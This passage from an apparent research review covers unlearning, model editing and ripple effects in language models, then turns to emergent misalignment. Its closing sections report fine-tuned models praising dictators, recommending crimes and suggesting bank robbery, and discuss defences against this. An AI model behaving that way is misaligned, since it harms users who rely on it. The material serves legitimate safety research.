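They first compared three published methods for locating knowledge, each of which picked 10% of the value vectors for training. On Llama, the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while a random 10% scored 0.529. On OLMo, the random choice led by more, scoring 0.582 against 0.542 for the best of the three. Perhaps these methods are bad at finding the right vectors. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) reports that its method for choosing critical weights gives better trade-offs than earlier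 ones, so the quality of the choice may matter.

The second experiment by Lee and colleagues removes this doubt by deciding the location beforehand:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the facts it was meant to keep, which gave them a reference model that had never seen the others.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the facts to be forgotten.
3. They ran the unlearning twice, once on those same vectors and once on a different random 10%.

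Knowing the true location made no clear difference. With one common unlearning method on Llama, the true vectors scored 0.619 and the other vectors 0.625. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, no difference was close to statistically significant, and the average gap in area never exceeded 0.018.

These unlearning methods depend only on the model's final output, so they may not push the weights towards their old values. The team therefore also trained the Llama model to match the reference model's MLP outputs at every layer, but the wrong vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true ones. As in the small network, one set of weights can compensate for a change in another.

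This is strong evidence that an edit doesn't have to target a fact's true location to achieve a good balance between forgetting and retention. But the main comparisons did not include retraining the models to see whether the facts came back.

### Editing where information enters

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, did run such a test and reached a more favourable view of localisation. They argue that the method of locating matters. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer, so it tends to pick those that turn knowledge into an answer. Changing these components may block one route to a fact without removing the fact. They wanted to change the MLP layers that first add the fact to the running sum, and they call these layers the fact-lookup mechanism.

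Their main test used athletes and the sports they play. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, because the model seems to be adding the information there. CounterFact's answers are too varied for probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLP layers that influence it most through those components.

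They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup, tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

When the team asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. These edits were also harder to reverse. The team retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the places chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers.

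Probes gave a possible reason. In the models edited by causal tracing, probes could still read the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. (This evidence is less independent than the retraining test, since the team had also used probes to choose the lookup layers.)

The advantage didn't appear everywhere. When the task was to change every player of one sport to golf, most ways of choosing weights did about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one set of edits. When the edits covered a whole sport, the model could guess the remaining players' sport from the half used in retraining. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered much, whichever weights the team had changed.

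Guo and colleagues present their results as a qualification of *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Their conflict with Lee and colleagues may also be smaller than it seems, because the two teams compared different kinds of location. A random 10% of all value vectors includes some from nearly every layer, so the "wrong" vectors in Lee's experiment could still change the information as it entered the running sum. Guo's team compared layers and components with different roles. The stage of the computation may matter even if the particular weights within that stage don't. The teams also measured different things. In terms of the small network, Lee's main test compares outputs after changing u or v, while Guo's retraining test measures how easily the old output returns.

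### Putting knowledge in a known place

Both disputes are hard to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows where it stores a given fact. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, propose checking instead whether a locating method behaves sensibly. It should pick similar weights for different wordings of one fact, pick more similar weights for related facts than for unrelated ones, and give more even scores on strings of random words. But a method could pass all three tests and still be wrong. For the fact that soppressata comes from Italy, it might always pick weights that recognise the word "soppressata" and miss those that link it to Italy.

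Another way to test locating methods is to treat one method's results as the truth and score the others against them. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular, because it shows only that two methods agree. Judging a method by whether edits succeed at the places it finds doesn't help either, because edits at random places can work equally well.

*LACUNA* avoids the problem by fixing the location before the model sees the data. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group a randomly scattered 5% of the weights in most of the model, with no overlap between groups. They then continued pre-training two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of personal data and ordinary text. They used gradient masking so that each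 person's data could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. Both models kept roughly their original scores on general benchmarks.

Three groups supplied people to forget and three supplied people to keep, so an ideal edit would change only the 15% of weights assigned to the first three. To measure precision, the team gave each weight a score s for how much, or in what direction, unlearning had changed it. The precision is the probability that

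s(weight inside the target set) > s(weight outside it)

for two weights picked at random. Perfect targeting gives 1 and untargeted changes give 0.5. The team tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported the most favourable one for each method.

They tested AlphaEdit and two unlearning methods, MemFlex and SimNPO. MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts of the model where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep differ, while SimNPO trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers unlikely. They compared these with an "oracle", a simple procedure that raises the error on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep. The oracle is given the weights that hold the data to forget and can change only those. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still recalled" is the percentage of tokens in the unwanted answers that the model still predicted correctly.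 MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and the table shows the change in score, in points.

| Model | Method | Precision | Still recalled | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | +0.1 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | −1.5 |
| | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | −1.8 |
| | Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 7 billion weights | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
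| | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| | Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

Precision hardly varies across the four kinds of personal data. AlphaEdit and MemFlex never exceeded 0.501, SimNPO ranged from 0.512 to 0.516, and the oracle ranged from 0.910 to 0.915. The oracle presumably falls short of 1 because some of the weights it was allowed to change hardly moved. MemFlex's result on the larger model shows that a method can suppress the unwanted answers completely without targeting the right weights.

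However, a precision of 0.5 is not as bad as it sounds. The target weights are scattered at random through every matrix, and AlphaEdit's formula generally changes every entry of the matrices it edits, so it could hardly match that pattern. The methods are also designed to change outputs, and many different weight changes can have the same effect on outputs. Whether precision matters depends on how well the forgetting lasts.

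To test this, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whose data the models had memorised. They then tried 200 times per person to extract the details of the 100 people the models were supposed to have forgotten. They recovered many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

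An edit to the true weights can last, but the experiment doesn't show that their location is the reason. The oracle differs from the other methods in its training procedure and in how many weights it changes, as well as which ones. The experiment didn't test the same procedure on a random 15% of the weights. Lee's experiment had a control of this kind and found no benefit from the true location, but it measured only forgetting and retention. Neither study compared how easily the knowledge comes back after edits to true and random locations.

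### Does planted knowledge resemble learned knowledge?

Ordinary pre-training lets every example change every weight, so there is little reason to expect a naturally learned fact to sit in a separate 5% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues also doubt that memories in such models are always very localised. Their training results suggest that confinement is unnatural, because the confined models memorised fewer details than when every weight could change. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, they memorised too few to be useful.

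The planted knowledge is also unusually easy to separate. By construction, details about the people to forget and the people to keep are stored in different weights, whereas in an ordinary model two similar people's details probably share some. The team made the task easier still by always using different kinds of data for the two sets, for example forgetting email addresses while keeping licence numbers. Some methods had difficulty when both sets contained the same kind of data. Even in these models, the 5% doesn't hold everything needed to recall a phone number. The rest of the network has to recognise the name and the question and turn the stored information into digits, and ordinary text and instruction training shaped those parts.

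Evidence from naturally learned knowledge is more mixed, but some of it supports the same conclusion as the oracle. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of vectors in the weights of two language models, each of which seemed to encode a particular concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Deleting the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract by adversarial prompting. This suggests that knowing where knowledge is stored helps to remove it, at least for concepts that have such a vector.

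Das and Roy (2026) found in *Where, What, and How to Forget* that broader abilities are partly concentrated in certain modules. They swapped activations between hazardous questions and harmless ones on the same topic, and measured how much each module affected the model's ability to answer. The top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B and 47% to 51% in two smaller models. That is well above the 20% an even spread would give, but around half the effect came from the other modules.

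Das and Roy then changed only the most relevant weights within those modules, steering the updates away from directions that matter for general performance. Changing 1% of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its score on a test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Changing 5% lowered the score only slightly more, to 38.8%, and general performance fell to 91.8% of its original level. Retraining still brought the knowledge back, though more slowly than after unlearning that changed the whole model. The main comparisons are with methods that change much more of the model, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right 1% and how much from changing only 1%.

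## Do edits to facts leave everything else unchanged?

Users will judge an edit by the model's answers, whichever layer it changes. An edit can change answers it should have left alone, or fail to change answers that depend on the edited fact. The neighbourhood score measures a small part of the first problem and none of the second.

### What should change and what should stay

Suppose an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's country of residence from France to the United States, where he moved in 2023. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes an edit implies its ripple effects. They test edits with six kinds of question, five of which apply directly to Messi's move.

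| Criterion | Question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | On which continent does Messi live? | North America (was Europe) |
| Compositionality I | What is the capital of the country where Messi lives? | Washington (was Paris) |
| Compositionality II | Where does the captain of the 2022 World Cup winners live? | United States (was France) |
| Subject aliasing | Where does Leo Messi live? | United States (was France) |
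| Relation specificity | Where was Messi born? | Argentina (unchanged) |

The sixth, preservation, concerns relations with several right answers. If an edit adds an award to Messi's list, the model should still name the old ones.

After an edit that moves Messi from France to the United States, facts about other people should stay the same, so the model should still output that Emmanuel Macron lives in France. The edit leaves some questions without a settled answer. For example, it implies that Messi no longer lives in Paris, but not which American city he lives in.

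### Spread that the neighbourhood score misses

A neighbourhood prompt for this edit might be "Emmanuel Macron lives in", which doesn't mention Messi. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) argued that such prompts are unlikely to reveal side effects. Its benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before the prompt, as in "Messi lives in the United States. Emmanuel Macron lives in". The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-J still preferred the right answer after a single edit.

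| | Ordinary prompt | Edited fact first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The extra sentence lowers even the unedited model's score, perhaps because models tend to repeat recent text from their input. With the sentence added, ROME scored 30 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 23 points below, compared with gaps of only 4 and 1 on ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning had the smallest gap, at 9 points, but this version of it performs much worse than ROME on reworded prompts.

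ROME's formula suggests why an edit can change unrelated completions. The edited layer adds the full new value whenever the subject's name appears, and later tokens can pick up that value through attention. Ordinary neighbourhood prompts never name the subject, so they can't reveal this effect. In one example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited GPT-2 Medium to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome".

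The edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. The neighbourhood score misses this because it compares only two answers, so the team measured how far the edited model's whole next-word distribution was from the unedited model's. Putting the edited fact at the start of the prompt made this distance about eleven times as large for MEMIT and five times as large for ROME, but only 1.6 times as large for fine-tuning.

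Short prompts also can't show what happens over a whole paragraph. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two articles, one about the subject of the edit (such as the Eiffel Tower) and one about something closely connected to it (such as the park where the tower stands). Classifiers trained mostly on GPT-4's ratings then scored the articles from 1 to 7.

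On Llama-2-7B-chat, articles about the subject scored 3.5 for agreement with previously true facts without an edit, but 1.9 after ROME and 2.0 after MEMIT. Scores for articles about the connected topic fell from 4.7 to 3.9 after ROME and 3.8 after MEMIT. Rosati and colleagues single out these two methods, but fine-tuning did about as badly on this model, scoring 2.1 for the subject and 3.7 for the connected topic. Scores on the usual short tests had almost no correlation with factual agreement in the articles (between −0.08 and 0.05), so they would not have revealed these drops.

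Some of this drift is legitimate, because an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change what stands near it. The ratings are also rough, since the human raters who checked them agreed only weakly. But some of the articles contain errors that the edit can't justify. Changing the birthplace of the actress Jeanne Moreau to Poland also made her teacher Polish. Moving the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its members and its style of music.

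### Consequences that do not follow

Cohen and colleagues built their benchmark, RippleEdits, from the Wikidata knowledge base, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. A wrong answer therefore means that the edit damaged something in the model or that the model failed to combine the new fact with those it already had.

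Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the editing method. Accuracy on aliases was at least 87%, but GPT-2 XL edited with ROME correctly answered only 27% of the logical generalisation questions and about 38% of each kind of compositional question. It also kept only 38% of the facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on them. ROME scored 54% on GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

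The models could often draw these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt instead. Cohen and colleagues tested this with a baseline that left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA-7B with popular subjects, this baseline scored 57% on logical generalisation, compared with 22% for ROME, and 78% on relation specificity, compared with 21%. Much of the failure must therefore come from how the edit changes the weights, not from an inability to reason.

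*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) attributes these failures to the way locate-then-edit methods treat facts as separate key–value pairs. Messi's move shows how this could cause errors. The question about the World Cup captain doesn't name Messi, so the model has to work out internally who the captain is. If it does so after the edited layer, it never uses the new value. The question about the capital names Messi, but ROME optimised the value to make the model output "United States", which may not help it look up a capital.

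The old fact may also remain in the network after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask trained on a small set of ROME edits could restore the original answers for other edited facts. This suggests that ROME hides old facts through a shared mechanism rather than erasing them. The paper gives this as the reason edits fail to propagate.

Newer methods still have this problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure on GPT-J with RippleEdits. GLAME, in the last row, uses a knowledge graph to carry an edit to related facts.

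| Method | Facts that should change and did (%) | Facts that should stay but broke (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

AlphaEdit broke the most facts. Its projection protects keys sampled from Wikipedia, but these tests include other facts about the edited subject, and the keys for those facts are almost identical to the edited key. Huang and colleagues also found that edits broke more facts when the keys to preserve were close to the edited key or to each other. They treat both patterns only as correlations, though ROME's overlap formula predicts the first.

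Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), uses logical rules to work out an edit's consequences and then plans all the new values together. It adds two penalties. One limits the size of each change, more strictly if its key is close to a key that should stay the same. The other discourages very different values for nearly identical keys, because

Ŵ(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂.

If two keys differ by 0.1 and their values differ by 5, the new matrix Ŵ has to magnify the difference between the keys fiftyfold, which is likely to change the values it produces for other keys too.

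On Llama-3-8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, while AlphaEdit scored 60.5% and 55.7%. Removing the first penalty lowered relation specificity by 16 points, and removing the second lowered logical generalisation by 11. The two failures therefore need different remedies, even though both depend on how close the keys are.

With JNO, however, a program rather than the model works out the consequences of each edit and adds them as extra edits. Huang and colleagues gave the other methods the same help. Even so, more than a quarter of JNO's answers in each of these two categories were wrong.

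### Shortcuts from subject to answer

An edit can pass the usual tests without teaching the model a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect that edits mostly create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that bypasses the words in between. A model edited to say that Messi lives in the United States might then also complete "Messi does not live in" with "the United States".

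The study tested nine locate-then-edit methods on two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The study also tested negated edits, which teach the model that her mother tongue is *not* English. The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama-3-8B gave the edit's target word ("English" in this example) on CounterFact.

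| Edit | Prompt ends with | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| "is English" | "is not" | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| "is not English" | "is" | 81.5 | 83.0 |

The values in the second and fourth rows should be low. The fourth row is stronger evidence, because an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English made the model answer that it is English. We would expect this if the model computes the key at the end of Darrieux's name, before it reads "is" or "is not". The second row is harder to interpret, because "not English" was already a correct completion before the edit and the main results include no unedited model for comparison.

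Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but Wiki-Counterfact is partly an exception. On that dataset, edited Llama models gave the target word for only 4–8% of negated prompts, although after negated edits, they still gave it for 34–56% of plain prompts.

In a second test, the edited model judges whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. On Qwen2.5-7B with CounterFact, MEMIT succeeded on 93.4% of direct prompts, but the model judged only 37.3% of the new statements correctly. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were probably still relying on the old facts.

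An edited model can contradict itself in longer answers for the same reason. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for answers in which the model states the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it.

The closest thing to a reply is *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026), which reports that several classic editing methods generalise unexpectedly well when applied to the latest models in ordinary chat. It argues that many models would fit the edited examples equally well, and that researchers have left the choice among them to the editing algorithm's poorly understood biases. This is compatible with the findings about shortcuts, because a model that uses a shortcut also fits the examples. But it suggests that the poor results may depend partly on how researchers set up the problem.

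### How damage builds up over many edits

A model in use would need repeated updates, so small side effects could accumulate. AlphaEdit's projection was meant to prevent this, but Liu, Liu and Li explain in *BetaEdit* why it does not.

The matrix K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate and PK₀ is small but not zero.

Suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05). K₀K₀ᵀ is then diagonal with entries 2 and 0.005. AlphaEdit treats the smaller entry as zero, so edits can still use the second coordinate. A successful edit to the key (0.8, 0.6) also changes the output for the preserved key (1, 0.05), by about 8% as much (0.05/0.6). Twelve such edits in the same direction would change the preserved key's output by as much as a full edit.

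Liu, Liu and Li measured this leakage as the size of (W + Δ)K₀ − V₀, where Δ is the total change to W so far. In Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage grew over the course of 2,000 CounterFact edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. MEMIT penalises errors on the preserved keys, whereas AlphaEdit relies on the projection alone.

Including past edits in the formula helps a great deal. For MEMIT with one edit at a time, the change at step t becomes

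Δ_t = r_t k_tᵀ (k_t k_tᵀ + Σ_{s<t} k_s k_sᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where r_t is the residual and the sum runs over the keys of all earlier edits. The sum obviously protects those edits, but it also preserves the model's general abilities, which is more surprising.

The explanation is that the sum makes each new change avoid the directions that earlier edits used. For two changes,

‖Δ₁ + Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + 2⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩,

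so the total is smaller when the changes overlap less. If 2,000 changes of length 1 all pointed the same way, their total length would be 2,000. If they were all orthogonal, it would be about 45. Liu, Liu and Li prove that including past edits always reduces the total, provided that no two edits pull in opposite directions.

In one test on Llama-3-8B, including past edits kept efficacy at 95.6% after 2,000 edits. Without them, efficacy was zero and the model had lost its general abilities. Doubling λ or adding random keys in place of the past ones also limited the total change somewhat, but notably fewer edits succeeded.

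BetaEdit restores the penalty on preserved keys and extends the projection to the keys of past edits, recomputing it about every 1,000 edits. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, in per cent. All three methods include past edits and make one edit at a time. The scoring is stricter than usual for CounterFact because the model's top answer has to be right.

| Edits | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts |
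|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.3 | 0.4 | 21.8 |
| 300 | MEMIT | 99.3 | 61.0 | 21.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 71.5 | 19.4 |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 70.4 | 19.0 |
| 5,000 | MEMIT | 87.1 | 65.4 | 14.4 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | BetaEdit | 89.0 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| 10,000 | MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | BetaEdit | 73.2 | 57.4 | 10.2 |

BetaEdit is the only one of these methods that still works after 10,000 edits, but by then more than a quarter of its edits fail and accuracy on unrelated facts has fallen by half. On Qwen3-4B, that accuracy fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. Most of this loss would not show up on a general benchmark, since Llama's MMLU score was 59.0 after 5,000 edits and only slightly lower after 10,000. After 10,000 edits from ZsRE, an easier dataset, BetaEdit had 96.6% efficacy and no loss of accuracy on unrelated facts.

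The method also works poorly when several edits share a subject, because their keys are then nearly the same and the edits conflict. This matters for ripple effects because a developer who handles Messi's move by editing in his new country, continent and league separately is making three edits with the same subject.

Making many edits can also damage abilities that locality scores don't test. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) describes a model whose MMLU score was unchanged after 1,000 edits, but which had become much worse at deciding when to trust a retrieved document over its own knowledge, including on unedited facts. The error in this judgement was twenty times as large as after a random weight change of the same size.

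Merging can also undo AlphaEdit's protection. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers institutions that each edit their own copy of a model and then combine the changes without sharing the edits. An existing merging rule multiplies each party's change ΔᵢP by a matrix Mᵢ, giving ΔᵢPMᵢ. Even if PK₀ is zero, PMᵢK₀ generally isn't, because Mᵢ can turn the preserved keys K₀ towards directions that P doesn't remove.

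When ten parties split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the merged model had an edit success of 79.7% and a neighbourhood score of 60.2%, compared with 97.1% and 64.4% when one party made all the edits. Plain averaging would avoid this new leak, since multiplying by a number doesn't change the keys' direction. Sugawara and Okada instead match the merging rule to AlphaEdit's formula, which removed the leak and most of the loss in edit success.

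Another approach is to apply a correction only when a prompt matches the edited fact. *ALOE* (2026) selects corrections by the meaning of the prompt. It kept at least 98% of answers to out-of-scope prompts unchanged, whereas AlphaEdit kept only 33–58% on Llama-3.1-8B. But ALOE gave the new answer to only 22–47% of reworded questions, so it preserves other answers largely by applying edits too narrowly.

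### Fine-tuning as an editor

In the experiment described earlier, Gangadhar and Stratos matched MEMIT on 10,000 CounterFact edits by fine-tuning GPT-J on extra data. They also measured how much each component of their method contributed. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above, and scores are percentages.

| Training | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the whole edited sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
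| Predict only its answer | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| Add prompts with random text in front | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| Add unrelated facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

Training on unrelated facts accounts for nearly all the improvement in locality. These facts serve much the same purpose as the leak penalties used for merging, which also rely on examples of inputs that should not change. For single edits on GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos used similar facts instead of random ones and reached a neighbourhood score of 69.0%, below ROME's 75.4%. Adding some ordinary Wikipedia text to the training data largely eliminated the repetitive writing that the method had caused. This raised the variety score to 609 and lowered the overall editing score by less than two points.

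Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, blame fine-tuning's poor reputation for model editing on the order of training. In earlier comparisons, researchers trained the model on one edit until it had learned it, then moved on to the next, so later edits interfered with earlier ones. Yang and colleagues instead used the standard procedure of going through all the edits several times in small batches, which worked substantially better. They improved the results further by choosing more carefully which weights to train.

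The BetaEdit experiments fit this diagnosis. When LoRA fine-tuning was applied one edit at a time, its efficacy on Llama-3-8B fell from 48% after 300 edits to zero after 5,000. Repeated passes over the edits help fine-tuning in roughly the same way that past keys help MEMIT, since both account for earlier edits while the model learns new ones.

Fine-tuning can also destroy the format in which a model writes out its reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) found this when testing editing methods on reasoning models that take images as well as text. Fine-tuning and LoRA both damaged the format, though they changed the weights enough for edits to generalise. Edits did not generalise under methods that made no deep changes to the weights, including in-context editing, which had done best in the tests by Cohen and colleagues.

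## Why narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour broadly

Editing one fact mostly disturbs facts that are related to it or have similar keys, but fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour much more broadly. A model fine-tuned only on insecure code may praise dictators or recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called emergent misalignment, is a clear case of a task vector changing behaviour far outside its task.

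### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

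Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team that tested it had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how far the change spreads.

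The most informative control kept the same flaws in the code and changed only its stated purpose, with the user now asking for flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not just on learning to write flawed code.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The matching sets of good advice did not cause broad misalignment.

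### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did in both training runs, and three more did in one. The effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67), mostly because of the models with over 200 billion weights. This is the opposite of the pattern in merged image classifiers, where larger models kept tasks better separated.

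Small models can also become broadly misaligned. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reports that other researchers have induced the effect in models with half a billion weights, using rank-1 LoRA in only a few layers. A very restricted weight change can therefore alter answers on many topics.

The measured rates also depend on the details of the test. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on harmless but unusual preferences. Kaczér and colleagues measured a similar rate, 4.0%, after training a small model on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. In Nadaf's own experiments with a 14-billion-weight model, the original control failed,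 because the copies trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training tends towards a broader solution, in which the model becomes bad in general. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the argument, this is because the broad solution requires a smaller weight change, measured by its norm (length), and is more stable.

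A network with two weights shows how narrow fine-tuning could change behaviour broadly. Weight s affects every prompt and weight d affects only medical ones. The tendency to give bad advice is 2s + d on medical prompts and 2s on all others, and both weights start at zero. Suppose fine-tuning trains the medical output towards 1. Gradient descent moves in the direction (2, 1), because s affects the medical output twice as strongly as d, and it ends at s = 0.4 and d = 0.2. This also raises the output on all other prompts to 0.8. The narrow solution, s = 0 and d = 1, would leave other prompts unchanged, but it requires a change of length 1, compared with 0.45 for the solution that gradient descent finds.

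A penalty on changes outside the task applies to s but not to d, so training settles on the narrow solution. But if the penalty is then removed and training continues until the medical output reaches 1.5, the gradient is still (2, 1), and the other prompts' output rises by 0.4. Soligo and colleagues saw the same fragility in real models, where a little training without the penalty made the misalignment spread again.

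Kaczér and colleagues tested a related penalty on Qwen2.5-7B. They minimised

L + λ D_KL(θ, θ0),

where L is the usual training error and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They calculated D_KL on the bad examples themselves, so the penalty also resisted the narrow behaviour. As an alternative, they mixed in 5% ordinary question-and-answer data, selected for being much harder for misaligned models to predict than for the aligned one. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions and to questions from the training field, each from a single run.

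| Training data | Ordinary training: unrelated / own field | With penalty: unrelated / own field | With selected data: unrelated / own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The last column shows a solution that is close to narrow. The model learned the bad behaviour in the field it was trained on about as fully as before, but almost none of it spread to other fields. The network can therefore hold such a solution, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

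Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to keep the effects of fine-tuning narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the step size to try to reach a different solution. They then compared pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other but stayed better aligned. On their two largest sets of questions, the biggest difference in alignment was between 1.5 and 4.1 points on a 100-point scale. All the runs minimised the same error with no penalty, so the result is not evidence that no narrow solution exists.

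### A persona already in the model

Another account is that the shared direction represents a kind of author. A language model learns from text by many kinds of author, and representing which kind is writing would help it predict that text. Examples of carelessly harmful work are evidence of a careless or malicious author, and a model that adopts this "persona" will show it on every topic. The account also explains the educational control, because a security course gives a well-meaning author a reason to write flawed code.

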